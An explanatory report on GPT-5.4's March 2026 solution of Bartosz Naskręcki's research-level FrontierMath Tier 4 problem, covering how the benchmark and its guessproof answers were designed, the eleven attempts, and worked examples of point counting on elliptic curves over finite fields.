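# GPT-5.4's solution of Bartosz Naskręcki's FrontierMath problem, March 2026

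## What happened in March 2026, and the terms needed to follow it

In March 2026 GPT-5.4, a language model from the American company OpenAI, solved a research-level mathematics problem that the Polish mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki had written to test such models. The problem belongs to FrontierMath, a collection of several hundred mostly unpublished problems that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to measure how well AI systems do mathematics. No model had solved it before. GPT-5.4 gave the right answer in one of eleven separate attempts and a wrong answer in the other ten.

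OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.4*. Epoch AI had access before the release, according to its note on the results, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Naskręcki responded on X on release day, writing that he was "deeply impressed"; the Indian broadcaster NDTV embedded the post with its date. The successful attempt must therefore have been over by then, though Epoch AI's note gives no date for it. The note was in circulation by 6 March, when longform.social's *GPT 5.4 solves previously unsolved math problem* (2026) quoted it.

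The two first-hand accounts give slightly different numbers of attempts. Epoch AI wrote that it ran the model "an additional ten times" on the whole of FrontierMath's hardest part, and that the success came in one of those runs. Naskręcki, in *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, analysed eleven attempts, labelled Iter 1 to Iter 10 and Final, which is the correct one. Epoch AI had probably already run the model once before adding the ten, though neither source confirms this. Because the extra runs covered that whole part of the benchmark, Epoch AI did not single out Naskręcki's problem for repeated tries.

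### Naskręcki and Epoch AI

Naskręcki was born in Poznań in 1986. He did his doctorate at the city's Adam Mickiewicz University and has been an assistant professor there since 2014, with research posts in Bayreuth and Bristol during the first few years. By July 2025 he was also Vice-Dean of the university's Faculty of Mathematics and Computer Science, according to Research in Poland (2025). When he spoke to the Polish Press Agency in September 2026, he was also affiliated with the Centre for Credible AI at Warsaw University of Technology, according to Nauka w Polsce's *Dr Naskręcki* (2026).

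Naskręcki works on the arithmetic side of algebraic geometry, which is the study of the shapes that polynomial equations describe. Work on the arithmetic side includes finding which points on those shapes have whole numbers or fractions as coordinates. He ranks a 2020 paper with Nuno Freitas and Michael Stoll highest in his list of his own work. It is about x² + y³ = zⁿ, a relative of Fermat's equation in which the three exponents differ. His FrontierMath problem comes from the same field, so he is well placed to judge the model's solution, which relatively few people could do.

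Epoch AI is a nonprofit that collects data on AI progress and tests new models. Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* describes how it grew out of a group of volunteers who began cataloguing machine-learning models in 2021. It does not build frontier models, so it is not scoring its own products, although OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath and has access to part of it.

### FrontierMath and its four tiers

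A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers compare AI systems. FrontierMath has four tiers of difficulty. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1 to 3 run from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. Epoch AI estimates in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* that a typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take several days. Naskręcki's problem is in Tier 4.

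| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Level | undergraduate to advanced graduate | research |
| Problems in March 2026 | 300 | 50 |
| Public samples among them | 10 | 2 |
| Private problems, used for scores | 290 | 48 |
| Problems since 12 June 2026 | 295 | 43 |

Scores normally cover only the private problems, so a Tier 4 percentage from March 2026 is a share of 48 problems, and each one counts for about two percentage points. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that models had solved 17 of the 48 at least once when OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.2 Pro set the previous record of 31%. After the March round the count was 20, and Naskręcki's problem is one of the three additions.

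On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of the benchmark, after addressing errors in 42% of the problems. In Tier 4 it corrected twelve problems and removed seven, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. It did not name the problems there, so that source does not show whether Naskręcki's was among them. The March percentages all come from the older version and should not be compared directly with scores on the new one.

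### GPT-5.4 (xhigh) and GPT-5.4 Pro

On 5 March, OpenAI released GPT-5.4, which appears in the ChatGPT app as GPT-5.4 Thinking, and GPT-5.4 Pro, which the company offers in *Introducing GPT-5.4* to people who want "maximum performance on complex tasks". Developers pay $30 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) they send to Pro, compared with $2.50 for GPT-5.4. The price of Pro's output is also twelve times as high.

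GPT-5.4 also has a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model works through a question before it answers. The setting ranges from "none" to "xhigh" (extra high). "GPT-5.4 (xhigh)" means the ordinary GPT-5.4 at the highest setting. This model solved Naskręcki's problem, while GPT-5.4 Pro did not.

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro are easy to confuse, partly because each solved a problem that no earlier model had solved. Pro's problem was by a different author. In a preliminary analysis, Epoch AI found that Pro had apparently come across a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Epoch AI's account of Naskręcki's problem includes no similar finding, and reports that an old paper helped GPT-5.4 reach its new result are about Pro.

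The headline scores are also easy to confuse. On Tier 4, OpenAI lists 27.1% for GPT-5.4 and 38.0% for GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI's ten additional runs of GPT-5.4 (xhigh) also scored 38%, but on pass@10, a more generous measure that counts a problem as solved if at least one of ten attempts is correct. Both 38% figures correspond to 18 of 48 problems, but the two sets differ because only the pass@10 set includes Naskręcki's problem.

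### A secret answer and an open problem

Mathematicians call a question open when no one yet knows the answer. Naskręcki's problem was never open in this sense, because he had the answer and a written solution when he submitted it. He and Epoch AI kept the answer from the models.

Some headlines gave the impression that mathematicians had not solved these problems either. The longform.social headline says GPT-5.4 solved a "previously unsolved math problem", which is true only if one adds "by an AI model", and it refers to a problem that Pro solved. Garry's List's *GPT-5.4 Cracked a 20-Year Math Problem* suggests that mathematicians had been stuck on the problem for two decades. Naskręcki actually spent those twenty years developing the ideas and expertise that went into the problem. According to the same article, he had proved the underlying result about eight years earlier, in a paper he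 never published.

A model that solves an open problem gives mathematics a new result. When a model solves a benchmark problem, the author already knows the answer, so people mostly learn about the model, although its method may be new. Benchmark problems can still be hard enough to take a specialist weeks, and an open problem may be open because few people have tried it.

The two kinds of problem also need different checks. For a known-answer problem, a grader can compare the model's answer with the author's, which is impossible when the author has no answer. In a separate collection, FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI provides each problem with a verifier, a program that tests whether a proposed solution has the required properties. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that some verifiers are very simple. If the task is to find whole numbers that satisfy an equation, the program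 substitutes the numbers and checks whether the equation holds. This check is quick even though finding the numbers may be too hard for anyone.

GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of these open problems in Epoch AI's evaluation at the time of the release. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that the model solved one later in March, a 2019 conjecture by the mathematicians Will Brian and Paul Larson, after two users, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, gave it the problem.

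### What an attempt consists of

An attempt, or run, is one try at the problem from scratch. The model keeps no memory of its other attempts, so it could not use a good idea from the fourth attempt in the fifth.

Each attempt takes place inside a test harness, the software that passes the problem to the model, lets it use certain tools, enforces limits and collects the answer. In Epoch AI's harness, the main tool is the programming language Python. The model can write short programs, run them and read the output. The main limit is on text. The harness stops an attempt when the model has read and written a total of one million tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one.

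After the model submits its final answer, the harness compares it with the answer key, which the problem's author supplied. A match earns one point. A wrong answer or a failure to submit earns nothing, however good the work behind it. So when Epoch AI reports that a model "solved" a problem, it means only that the final answer was right. For this problem, the public evidence on whether the reasoning was also sound is the judgement of Naskręcki, who examined the successful attempt and was satisfied that it was good mathematics.

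Each attempt leaves a transcript, a record of what the model wrote and computed along the way. By Naskręcki's count, the transcripts of the ten unsuccessful attempts total 26,128 lines, and the shortest has 1,909.

### What is public and what is secret

Hardly anyone has seen the problem. In a second, longer post on X, which Garry's List reproduces in full, Naskręcki explained that it is still used to test models and will stay in the benchmark with the other 47 private problems. Neither he nor Epoch AI can therefore disclose any of its text or the solutions. If the problem became public, it could end up in later models' training data, and a correct answer would then prove little. The answer and the eleven transcripts are secret for the same reason.

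Three things are public. Epoch AI's note devotes only a few sentences to the event: the ten additional runs, the one success, the name of the author. Naskręcki's posts add his reaction and a loose description of how the attempts went. The third and by far the most detailed source is his report on the eleven attempts, which Epoch AI approved for publication. In it he gives the field, arithmetic algebraic geometry, and the form of the answer, a large integer. He also describes seven steps of the official solution, in terms so general that they reveal little of the method. His own write-up of that solution fills 13 pages, as he told the Polish Press Agency for Science in Poland's *Polish mathematician reveals secrets behind AI test that no human could pass*. (Some press reports attached the 13 pages to the problem itself.)

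The report should be treated with some care as evidence. Naskręcki anonymised it, referring to the model only as a "frontier LLM", meaning a large language model of the most advanced kind. Only his post on X connects the eleven attempts with OpenAI and GPT-5.4. He produced the report with Claude Code, an AI programming tool from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, and described it as a semi-automatic summary, to be read as a very basic overview. The main result, one correct answer in eleven attempts, is about as reliable as it can be while the problem stays secret, because it comes from Naskręcki, who wrote the answer key, and fits what Epoch AI published. The finer measurements, such as how much of the solution each failed attempt had found, depend on a reading of transcripts that outsiders cannot repeat.

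The open problem solved later in the month had no such obstacle. Epoch AI retires an open problem once a model has solved it, and has published GPT-5.4 Pro's full transcript on its website.

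## How the problem was written so that a model could not guess the answer

Epoch AI finished collecting problems for Tier 4 in the spring of 2025, and Naskręcki submitted his in May. A program would grade the responses, so every problem needed a single definite answer. A model can sometimes guess such an answer without doing the mathematics, and much of the work of writing a Tier 4 problem went into preventing this.

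### Recruiting the authors

Epoch AI first contacted mathematicians and offered to pay for problems. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* gives the reward as $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini could not solve. The offer did not work very well. Many mathematicians did not know the sender and did not find the message credible, and others were not interested in the money, according to participant Aravind Asok's *Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update* (2025).

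To speed things up, Epoch AI invited authors to a two-day meeting in Berkeley, California, in May 2025. It advertised on social media and wrote to some people directly. Some applicants had to interview with Elliot Glazer, the project's lead mathematician, and write a draft problem. Those who came had their travel and lodging paid and received $1,500.

Thirty mathematicians took part, most of them from California. Naskręcki was the only Pole and one of five Europeans, according to a text from his university carried by Research in Poland. Garry's List says he co-authored problems with Ken Ono and Ravi Vakil, two of the best-known participants, but the university says only that he worked alongside them.

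Participants signed a non-disclosure agreement. According to Scientific American, it required them to discuss the problems only on the messaging app Signal, because a language model might scan ordinary e-mail and learn the problems. The magazine called the meeting clandestine. Asok disputes this, saying that the agreement covered only information about the problems and that the meeting was closed so that people could speak freely.

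### The rules

Epoch AI gave the authors three written criteria, which Asok reproduces:

- The answer must be definite, and a computer must be able to check it. It could be a large integer, an exact expression for a real number, or several such objects together.
- The answer must be "guessproof". Random attempts and simple brute force should have a negligible chance of success, and the author should be confident that anyone who finds the answer has reasoned through the mathematics.
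- If the solution needs heavy computation, the author must supply the programs, and together they must run in under an hour on standard hardware.

Naskręcki told Science in Poland that the problem also had to be completely new, with no existing solution online. Epoch AI asked those coming to Berkeley to prepare a problem in advance that tested a technique from their own research.

Epoch AI has described the Tier 4 problems as "short-term research projects", a phrase that *AI co-mathematician* (2026) quotes. By Asok's account, the participants mostly did not see them that way and thought of their task simply as writing suitable problems. He points out that in research, one often does not know beforehand whether a question has an answer, or whether anyone can compute it. The rules guarantee that each problem has an answer that can be computed, and many mathematicians would agree that knowing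 a problem is soluble can make it much easier to solve. Writing suitable problems was harder in some fields than in others, and one geometer found it quite difficult to write anything interesting within the constraints.

### Trials against o4-mini

In Berkeley the authors worked in five groups of six, one each for number theory, analysis, algebraic geometry, topology and geometry, and combinatorics. Most had already submitted problems, but few knew which problems a model could solve easily. They spent most of the first day testing their draft problems on models and reading the models' displayed reasoning.

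Some drafts were solved quickly. On the Saturday evening, Ono gave o4-mini a question that he thought experts would recognise as an open problem in number theory, suitable for a doctoral student. He told Scientific American that the model spent two minutes on the literature, then tried a simpler version of the question, and had a correct solution after about ten minutes.

Sometimes the displayed reasoning showed that the model had reached the correct answer by solving a much simpler related problem that happened to have the same answer. Asok compares this to an exam candidate who would fail for "getting the right answer for the wrong reason". A draft problem that allowed this broke the second rule, even if its answer was a long number, and the author had to change it so that the simpler problem gave a different answer.

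The problem writers also tried to allow for better models. If a model's displayed reasoning suggested that it was close to the answer, they feared that a later model would solve the problem. Polskie Radio's *Polish mathematician helps craft ultra-hard exam to test AI's limits* (2025) reports that the group rejected many proposals because models found the right approach too quickly. The project had been collecting Tier 4 problems for months before the group's weekend meeting, although the article gives the impression that all fifty came out of it. Scientific American reports that the group found ten problems that o4-mini could not solve. A panel of judges assessed the new problems together with the older ones.

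These trials tested the problems against the models of spring 2025, so a problem could go unsolved because it needed a deep idea or because it exposed a weakness that the next generation of models would not share. Asok gives examples of such weaknesses. In topology and geometry, the models could not draw and manipulate simple pictures such as knot diagrams. In algebraic geometry, they responded differently to a problem stated in terms of shapes than to the same problem stated in algebra, although human specialists move between the two fairly easily. An author could therefore make a problem harder for o4-mini by rewording it, without adding any mathematics.

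### Naskręcki's problem

Naskręcki based the problem on a result of his own. In an interview with Science in Poland, he called the problem "essentially my buried scientific work". Garry's List reports that he took the result from his unpublished paper, "spiced it up" to make it as hard as possible, and tried it on o4-mini at its high effort setting (o4-mini-high). The site belongs to an investor and does not name its source for these details. Still, an unpublished paper would fit his phrase and the rule that problems be new, and a trial on o4-mini would be expected because that was the model participants were trying to beat in Berkeley.

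No public source describes how Naskręcki made the problem harder. He may have added steps, chosen a larger case, or blocked a shortcut that a model had found. He described the solution as a chain of seven steps. Such a problem would test the weakness that Asok's colleagues saw in combinatorics, where models applied standard methods well but got stuck when a problem needed several steps and some ingenuity, even when given the right literature or the correct first steps.

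Naskręcki chose a very large number as the answer so that a model could not guess it by chance. The problem asks for the exact value of a sum over a family of algebraic objects, so one mistake about which objects belong to the family can make the total wrong.

Naskręcki's written solution is 13 pages long. The summary at the top of NDTV's *Deeply Impressed* is one place that mistakenly gives this as the length of the problem. It also says the problem took nearly 20 years to design. NDTV labels the summary as AI-generated and checked by its newsroom.

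### Did it take 20 years?

Three different periods appear in accounts of the problem:

| Source | Claim | Counting back |
|---|---|---|
| Polskie Radio, August 2025 | expertise from 15 years of research | about 2010 |
| Naskręcki's post, March 2026 | a task "curated for about 20 years" | about 2006 |
| Garry's List, March 2026 | core result proved about eight years earlier | about 2018 |

These dates fit his career if each refers to something different. In 2006 he was 19 or 20, eight years before his doctorate. In 2010 he won a prize for a student paper, according to the announcement of a talk he gave, AISPL's *Mathematical discovery in the age of AI* (2026). So 15 years is roughly the length of his research career up to 2025, and 20 years also includes his time as a student. By 2018 he had his doctorate and was publishing in the field.

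The final form of the problem dates from 2025. Epoch AI was still recruiting authors for Tier 4 early that year, and that project's rules shaped the question. Naskręcki probably used the word "curated" to describe the ideas behind the problem, since he said in the interview that he had put into it everything he had learned in his years of study and work.

### What such a question looks like

One of the two public Tier 4 problems is by Ono. It begins with definitions on the upper half-plane, the part of the complex plane above the real axis, where number theorists study highly symmetric functions called modular forms. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) presents it to show what the tier is like, with the comment "Just read the problem." Most people would need a course in number theory to understand the question. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, such problems can take an expert weeks, and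 Naskręcki thought that a mathematician with a doctorate would need at least a month to find an approach.

One of the public samples in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems*, from the easier tiers, shows more simply how the answers work. It asks how many essentially different sets of four matrices, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, satisfy certain equations. The equations describe the ways of rearranging five objects, and a known theory then reduces the question to counting the ways to write 1,000 as a sum of 1s, 4s, 5s and 6s, where the 1s, 4s and 5s each come in two kinds. The answer is 625,243,878,951.

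A model that could not do the exact count but could estimate the answer to within 6% would still have to guess among about 75 billion whole numbers, since 6% of a number this size is about 37.5 billion in either direction. Even if the model could also prove what the last three digits were, about 75 million candidates would remain.

Better estimates do not help much. Once the problem has become a count of sums, there is a standard first approximation:

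1000⁶ ÷ (720 × 2400) ≈ 578.7 billion

Here 720 is 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 2,400 is the product of the seven available sizes, 1 × 1 × 4 × 4 × 5 × 5 × 6. The result is about 7% too low. A standard refinement adds half the sum of the seven sizes to 1,000, giving 1,013, which reduces the error to about 0.015%. That would be excellent for most practical purposes, but the answer is still off by 91 million and receives no credit.

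In three of its failed attempts at Naskręcki's problem, GPT-5.4 submitted numerical estimates that Naskręcki found were 6.4% to 6.8% too high. In two others, it submitted zero. The three estimates might have scored well on a test that gave credit for being close. If the true answer had been zero, as it is for many questions in mathematics, two mistaken attempts would have been marked correct.

### When a large number is still guessable

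A model can still guess a large answer by guessing a formula for it. Another public sample problem, which Epoch AI rates as low in difficulty, is to count the solutions of x³y + y³z + z³x = 0 in a finite number system with 5¹⁸ elements, treating solutions that differ only by scaling as the same. A short program finds 6, 26 and 126 solutions in the systems with 5, 25 and 125 elements. The obvious guess is one more than the number of elements, which would give 3,814,697,265,626 for the system in the problem.

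The correct answer is 3,814,708,984,376. The pattern holds for the first five powers of 5 but breaks at the sixth and at every later multiple of six, including 18. A guess based on the pattern is wrong by only about three parts in a million, but a test that asked for an exact integer would catch it.

Another guess does work, however. A theorem called the Hasse–Weil bound limits how far the number of solutions can be from the number in the simple pattern, and here the true count is exactly at the upper limit. A model that used the theorem and guessed the upper limit would get all thirteen digits right without working out why the count is that high. Anyone writing a guessproof problem has to look for such shortcuts, and the trials in Berkeley were useful largely because the models sometimes found them before the problem writers did.

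Problem writers seem to have varied in how carefully they guarded against guessing. In a discussion under *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a 2025 essay about the easier tiers, one contributor describes guessproofness as a critical constraint that he kept in mind throughout. He adds that another contributor, Daniel Litt, had written that he hadn't fully taken in the requirement. For Naskręcki's problem, the public evidence is that he chose the answer with guessing in mind and that the five guesses in GPT-5.4's failed attempts were all wrong.

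### What an exact answer does not test

The great advantage of an exact answer is that grading it takes almost no work. Ten runs of GPT-5.4 on the 48 private problems gave up to 480 answers, which a program can compare with the key in minutes. Specialists would have needed months to referee that many proofs, and they would sometimes have disagreed.

The disadvantage of numerical answers is that mathematicians mostly want proofs. Epoch AI reported in January 2026 that some Tier 4 authors had noticed the difference in earlier models' solutions. Jay Pantone, who works in combinatorics, found the solutions to his two problems valid, but both used numerical shortcuts he had not intended. Ono was generally favourable about a solution to one of his problems, though he thought the explanation lacked some rigour. The same question arises with Naskręcki's problem, because the successful attempt used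 a program to get the number instead of deriving it on paper.

*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* goes further. Its author had helped select problems for competitions with numerical answers, and found it surprisingly hard to write creative ones in that format. He thought the main idea in such competitions is often familiar and the difficulty lies in calculating correctly. His evidence concerned the easier tiers and models from early 2025, so it is weaker evidence about a problem from a specialist's unpublished research. But the general worry applies to problems of any difficulty. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites earlier research in which models often reached correct answers through incorrect reasoning, and doubts that rules against guessing fully address this.

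A well-chosen problem can make the answer test some of the reasoning behind it. One Tier 4 author, whose problem was still unsolved in January 2026, told Epoch AI he thought models got it wrong because they make a plausible assumption and do not try to prove it. He had needed a proof when he met the question in his research, and he found that the truth was more subtle. Skipping the proof in such a problem leads to the wrong number, but a correct number still does not show whether the model had a proof or was lucky in its assumptions.

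The format also depends on the author having made no mistake, and few people check for one because the problems are kept secret. Even the first public sample, on a different question in number theory, contained a formula that made no sense as printed. The sample had been online for about four months before a reader reported the error, which the author then corrected. When the answer is a very large integer, a match between the model and the key is good evidence that both are right, because two faulty calculations are unlikely to agree on every digit unless they share the same error. GPT-5.4's success therefore gives some support to Naskręcki's answer.

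Other groups have asked for proofs and accepted the extra work. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research in *First Proof*, each of which requires a proof as its answer. Epoch AI later used a computer to check proofs in its benchmark of 68 open problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes this benchmark, in which a model must write a complete proof or disproof in the proof-checking language Lean. A model gets no credit for guessing a number or for relying on an unproved assumption.

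## The mathematics the solution needs

Naskręcki has disclosed little about his problem except that it is in arithmetic algebraic geometry and asks for a sum over a family of algebraic objects. He has not said what the objects are, how many there are, or what number belongs to each. Garry's List adds that he drew on Galois theory, which studies the symmetries among the solutions of an equation. The standard methods of arithmetic algebraic geometry give a fair idea of the work involved, and Naskręcki has used many of them in published papers.

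### Equations in finite number systems

Number theorists have studied the solutions of polynomial equations for more than 2,000 years, according to the Simons Foundation's *Elliptic Curves* (2021). A polynomial equation uses only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The graph of x² + y² = 1, for example, is a circle, and some points on it, such as (3/5, 4/5), have fractions as coordinates. Mathematicians in Naskręcki's field use what they know about a graph's shape to find such points.

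Many questions in this area concern finite number systems. In the system with 7 elements, the numbers are 0 to 6, and each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 7. So 4 + 5 = 2 and 4 × 4 = 2. Division by any number except 0 also works, and mathematicians call such a system a finite field. An equation can have only finitely many solutions in a finite field, so they can be counted.

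Over the field with 7 elements, x² + y² = 1 has eight solutions. One can count them by drawing lines through the solution (−1, 0), instead of testing all 49 pairs of numbers. Each line with a slope from 0 to 6 meets the circle at exactly one other point, and the vertical line meets it at no other point. That makes seven other points, or eight with (−1, 0). The same argument gives 1,000,004 solutions over the field with 1,000,003 elements, where testing every pair would take about a trillion trials. The argument needs a correction in fields where −1 has a square root. In the field with 5 elements, for example, two of the five slopes give no new point, so the equation has only four solutions.

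Points on elliptic curves, which have equations such as y² = x³ + ax + b, are harder to count. A line through one known point can meet the curve at two others or at none, so the trick with slopes fails. Over a field with p elements, mathematicians write the number of points as p + 1 − t, counting one extra "point at infinity" where the vertical lines meet. The number t varies irregularly from curve to curve, but the Hasse–Weil bound puts it between −2√p and 2√p.

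A computer can find t for one curve even when p has hundreds of digits. Adding up the results for an astronomically large family requires an argument about the whole family, because a computer cannot go through the curves one at a time.

### Adding up the points on twenty curves

The following sum is an illustration. It does not come from Naskręcki or Epoch AI, and it is far easier than a Tier 4 problem.

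A curve y² = x³ + ax + b is non-singular if it has no sharp point and does not cross itself. How many points do all the non-singular curves of this form over the field with 5 elements have altogether?

Five choices for a and five for b give 25 equations. A curve of this form is singular when 4a³ + 27b² = 0. Over this field, that happens for the five pairs (a, b) = (0, 0), (2, 2), (2, 3), (3, 1) and (3, 4). Each of the other 20 curves has 6 − t points, so the answer is 20 × 6 minus the sum of their t values.

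The t values sum to zero, which can be proved without calculating any of them. The squares in this field are 0, 1 and 4, so 2 and 3 are not squares. Putting a 2 in front of the y² in a curve y² = f(x) gives 2y² = f(x), which is called a twist of the original. At any x where f(x) is 1 or 4, the original curve has two points and the twist has none. The reverse is true where f(x) is 2 or 3, and each curve has one point where f(x) is 0. Together the curves have two points for each of the five values of x, plus one point at infinity on each, which makes 12. So if one curve has 6 − t points, its twist has 6 + t, and their t values cancel in the sum.

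Here is the calculation for y² = x³ + x + 1:

| x | x³ + x + 1 | y on the curve | y on its twist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 and 4 | none |
| 1 | 3 | none | 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 and 4 | none |
| 3 | 1 | 1 and 4 | none |
| 4 | 4 | 2 and 3 | none |
| Points, including infinity | | 9 | 3 |

So t is −3 for the curve and 3 for the twist. The twist is also one of the 20 curves, because substituting X = 2x and Y = 4y turns its equation into Y² = X³ + 4X + 3. The 20 curves form ten such pairs, and the two curves in each pair have 12 points together, so the total is 120. The number of points varies a good deal from curve to curve (y² = x³ + 2x has two and its twist has ten), but the argument does not require counting them for each curve.

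The t values sum to 0, but the answer is 120, so someone could find the cancellation, the only clever step, and still submit 0. Naskręcki attributes GPT-5.4's two submissions of 0 to roughly this error. The model had treated one part of the answer being zero as if there were no objects to add up.

### The seven steps of the official solution

Naskręcki's report labels the seven steps of the official solution S1 to S7 and briefly describes each, referring to a familiar kind of idea. The 20 curves illustrate some of these ideas, and others are easier to see in *Diophantine triples and K3 surfaces* (Kazalicki and Naskręcki, 2021). Neither is evidence about what the secret problem contains.

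A Diophantine triple is a set of three different non-zero numbers such that the product of any two of them is one less than a square. The numbers 1, 3 and 8 are an example, because 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, 1 × 8 + 1 = 9 and 3 × 8 + 1 = 25. Kazalicki and Naskręcki count such triples over finite fields. If the three numbers are a, b and c, and the three squares are x², y² and z², then

(x² − 1)(y² − 1)(z² − 1) = (abc)²

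For a fixed product abc = k, this equation describes a surface, and each triple with that product gives points on it. One can therefore count triples by counting points on these surfaces.

S1 is to "identify a relevant lower-dimensional structure." A curve has one dimension and a surface has two. One standard way to count the points on a surface is to cut it into curves, count the points on each and add the results. Fixing z in the equation above usually leaves an elliptic curve in x and y. There are often many ways to cut a surface, and most of them lead to curves that are no easier to handle.

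In S2 the solver determines a key numerical invariant, a number that stays the same when an object's coordinates change. For example, the number t is an invariant of an elliptic curve. Replacing x by −x and y by 2y over the field with 5 elements turns y² = x³ + x + 1 into y² = x³ + x + 4, and t is −3 for both. An invariant can also determine other quantities. From t = −3 over the field with 5 elements, a standard formula gives 27 points for the same curve over the field with 25 elements and 108 over the field with 125.

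S3, which Naskręcki calls "deep geometric structure", means recognising that the objects belong to a special class. This can save an enormous amount of work, because theorems about the class can then be used. The surfaces in the paper on triples are K3 surfaces, two-dimensional relatives of elliptic curves. The number of points on a K3 surface over a finite field depends on 22 quantities that are usually hard to find. For these surfaces, 19 of them are as simple as possible and the other three come from one elliptic curve, but this isn't obvious to a non-specialist from the equation.

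Knowing that a helpful elliptic curve exists is not enough for a calculation. One also needs its equation, and S4 is the step in which the solver derives "explicit auxiliary objects". For the surface with product k, Kazalicki and Naskręcki found the curve

y² = x(k²(1 + k²)³ + 2(1 + k²)²x + x²)

S5 then expresses the count in terms of these auxiliary objects. In the paper, the number of points on the surface over a field with p elements is

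p² − 5p + 7 ± (t² − p)

where t belongs to the elliptic curve. The sign is plus if k² + 1 is a square and minus if it is not. (The cases k = 0 and k² = −1 need separate treatment.) For p = 5 and k = 1, the elliptic curve has t = 0 and the sign is minus, so the formula gives 7 + 5 = 12. This is small enough to check by hand. Over the field with 5 elements, x² − 1 equals 4 when x is 0, equals 3 when x is 2 or 3, and is otherwise 0. A product of three such numbers equals 1 only when one of them is 4 and the other two are 3. There are three positions for the 4 and two choices of variable for each 3, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12.

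In S6 the solver works out which subsets satisfy the problem's constraints. This step can change the answer completely. A Diophantine triple must have three different numbers. In each of the 12 solutions just counted, two of the three squares are equal, so two of the numbers in the triple are equal, as in 2, 2, 4. The surface therefore has 12 points, but there are no Diophantine triples with product 1 over this field.

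The total for the elliptic curves is just as sensitive to what one includes:

| What to count over the field with 5 elements | Total |
|---|---|
| Points on the 20 non-singular curves | 120 |
| The same, without the points at infinity | 100 |
| Points on all 25 curves, singular ones included | 150 |
| Points on the non-singular curves, taking equations that differ only by a change of coordinates as one curve | 72 |

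All four questions are reasonable, and a solver who understood the geometry perfectly could still answer the wrong one. Naskręcki suspects that GPT-5.4's three numerical estimates were too high because the model misjudged how many objects satisfied the constraints.

The last step, S7, is "global cancellation", which uses symmetry to simplify the final calculation. Pairing each curve with its twist gives a cancellation of this sort. Someone who examined the 20 curves one at a time would see t take values from −4 to 4 in no apparent order, and would notice the cancellation only after comparing each curve with its twist. The illustration needs little else, but the official solution uses this idea after six other steps, and only GPT-5.4's successful attempt included it in full.

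### Naskręcki's own research

After the result, Naskręcki promised a further post about his field and the qualities that such questions demand. His user page at the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), *User:Bartosz Naskrecki*, lists elliptic curves, the theory of motives and the mathematics of crystals among his specialities. Motives are an attempt to describe what the different ways of measuring a shape have in common. Wojciech Gajda, his doctoral supervisor, gives the title of Naskręcki's 2014 thesis as "Ranks in families of elliptic curves and modular forms". The rank of an elliptic curve is, roughly, the number of independent solutions in fractions from which one can build the others.

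Finite fields are useful even for questions about fractions. In *Mordell-Weil ranks of families of elliptic curves associated to Pythagorean triples* (2012), Naskręcki reduced a geometric object to finite fields and used the results to set an upper limit on a rank. This work, like much of his later work, needed families of curves, but the paper he ranks highest, written with Freitas and Stoll, is about individual equations. Its preprint, *The generalized Fermat equation with exponents 2, 3, n* (2017), gives surprising solutions of x² + y³ = zⁿ, such as 13² + 7³ = 2⁹. For each n from 6 upwards, mathematicians already knew that there are only finitely many solutions in whole numbers with no common factor, but it is difficult to find them all and prove that none is missing.

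The work closest in form to the disclosed description of the problem is on sums over families. In their paper on Diophantine triples, Kazalicki and Naskręcki count points on the surface for a single product k, but they also let k vary, so that the surfaces together form a three-dimensional object. Over the field with 5 elements, the surfaces for k = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 have 98, 12, 1, 1 and 12 points. The total is 124, which is 5³ − 1, and for any odd prime p the total is p³ − 1. They proved this by slicing the object by values of z instead of k, which gives surfaces whose points are much easier to count.

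Kazalicki and Naskręcki's formula for each k contains t², where t belongs to the elliptic curve for that k. Two counts of the same points must agree, so they set the sum of these formulas equal to the known total. This gave them a new result, the sum of t² over the family, although the individual values remain irregular. For p = 7, there are six curves, and their t² values add up to 16. The general formula includes a coefficient from a modular form, one of the highly symmetric functions that also appear in Ono's public Tier 4 problem.

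Twisting does not help with this sum. A curve and its twist have opposite values of t, so their squares are equal and add instead of cancelling. For the 20 curves in the illustration, the squares add up to 96. Over a field with p elements, where p is at least 5, the total for the same family is (p − 1)(p² − 1), but proving this formula takes a different argument.

In *Second moments and the bias conjecture for the family of cubic pencils* (2020), Kazalicki and Naskręcki studied sums of this type more generally. They took two polynomials P and Q of degree at most 3 and considered the curves y² = P(x)k + Q(x), one for each value of k. For a typical choice of P and Q, they expressed the sum of t² over the family in terms of the number of points on one curve of a more complicated type. For a prime near a million, this replaces about a million point counts with one. They described the result as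 surprising and used it to study a conjecture that such sums are, on average, slightly lower than their main term.

A third paper, Naskręcki's *On a certain hypergeometric motive of weight 2 and rank 3* (2017), connects a family of K3 surfaces with pairs of elliptic curves. This implies an identity between two sums over a finite field with q elements. The sum for the K3 surface looks complicated, but it equals q² times the square of a simpler sum, minus q. The formulas alone give little reason to look for this identity, and Naskręcki proved it using the geometry of the surfaces.

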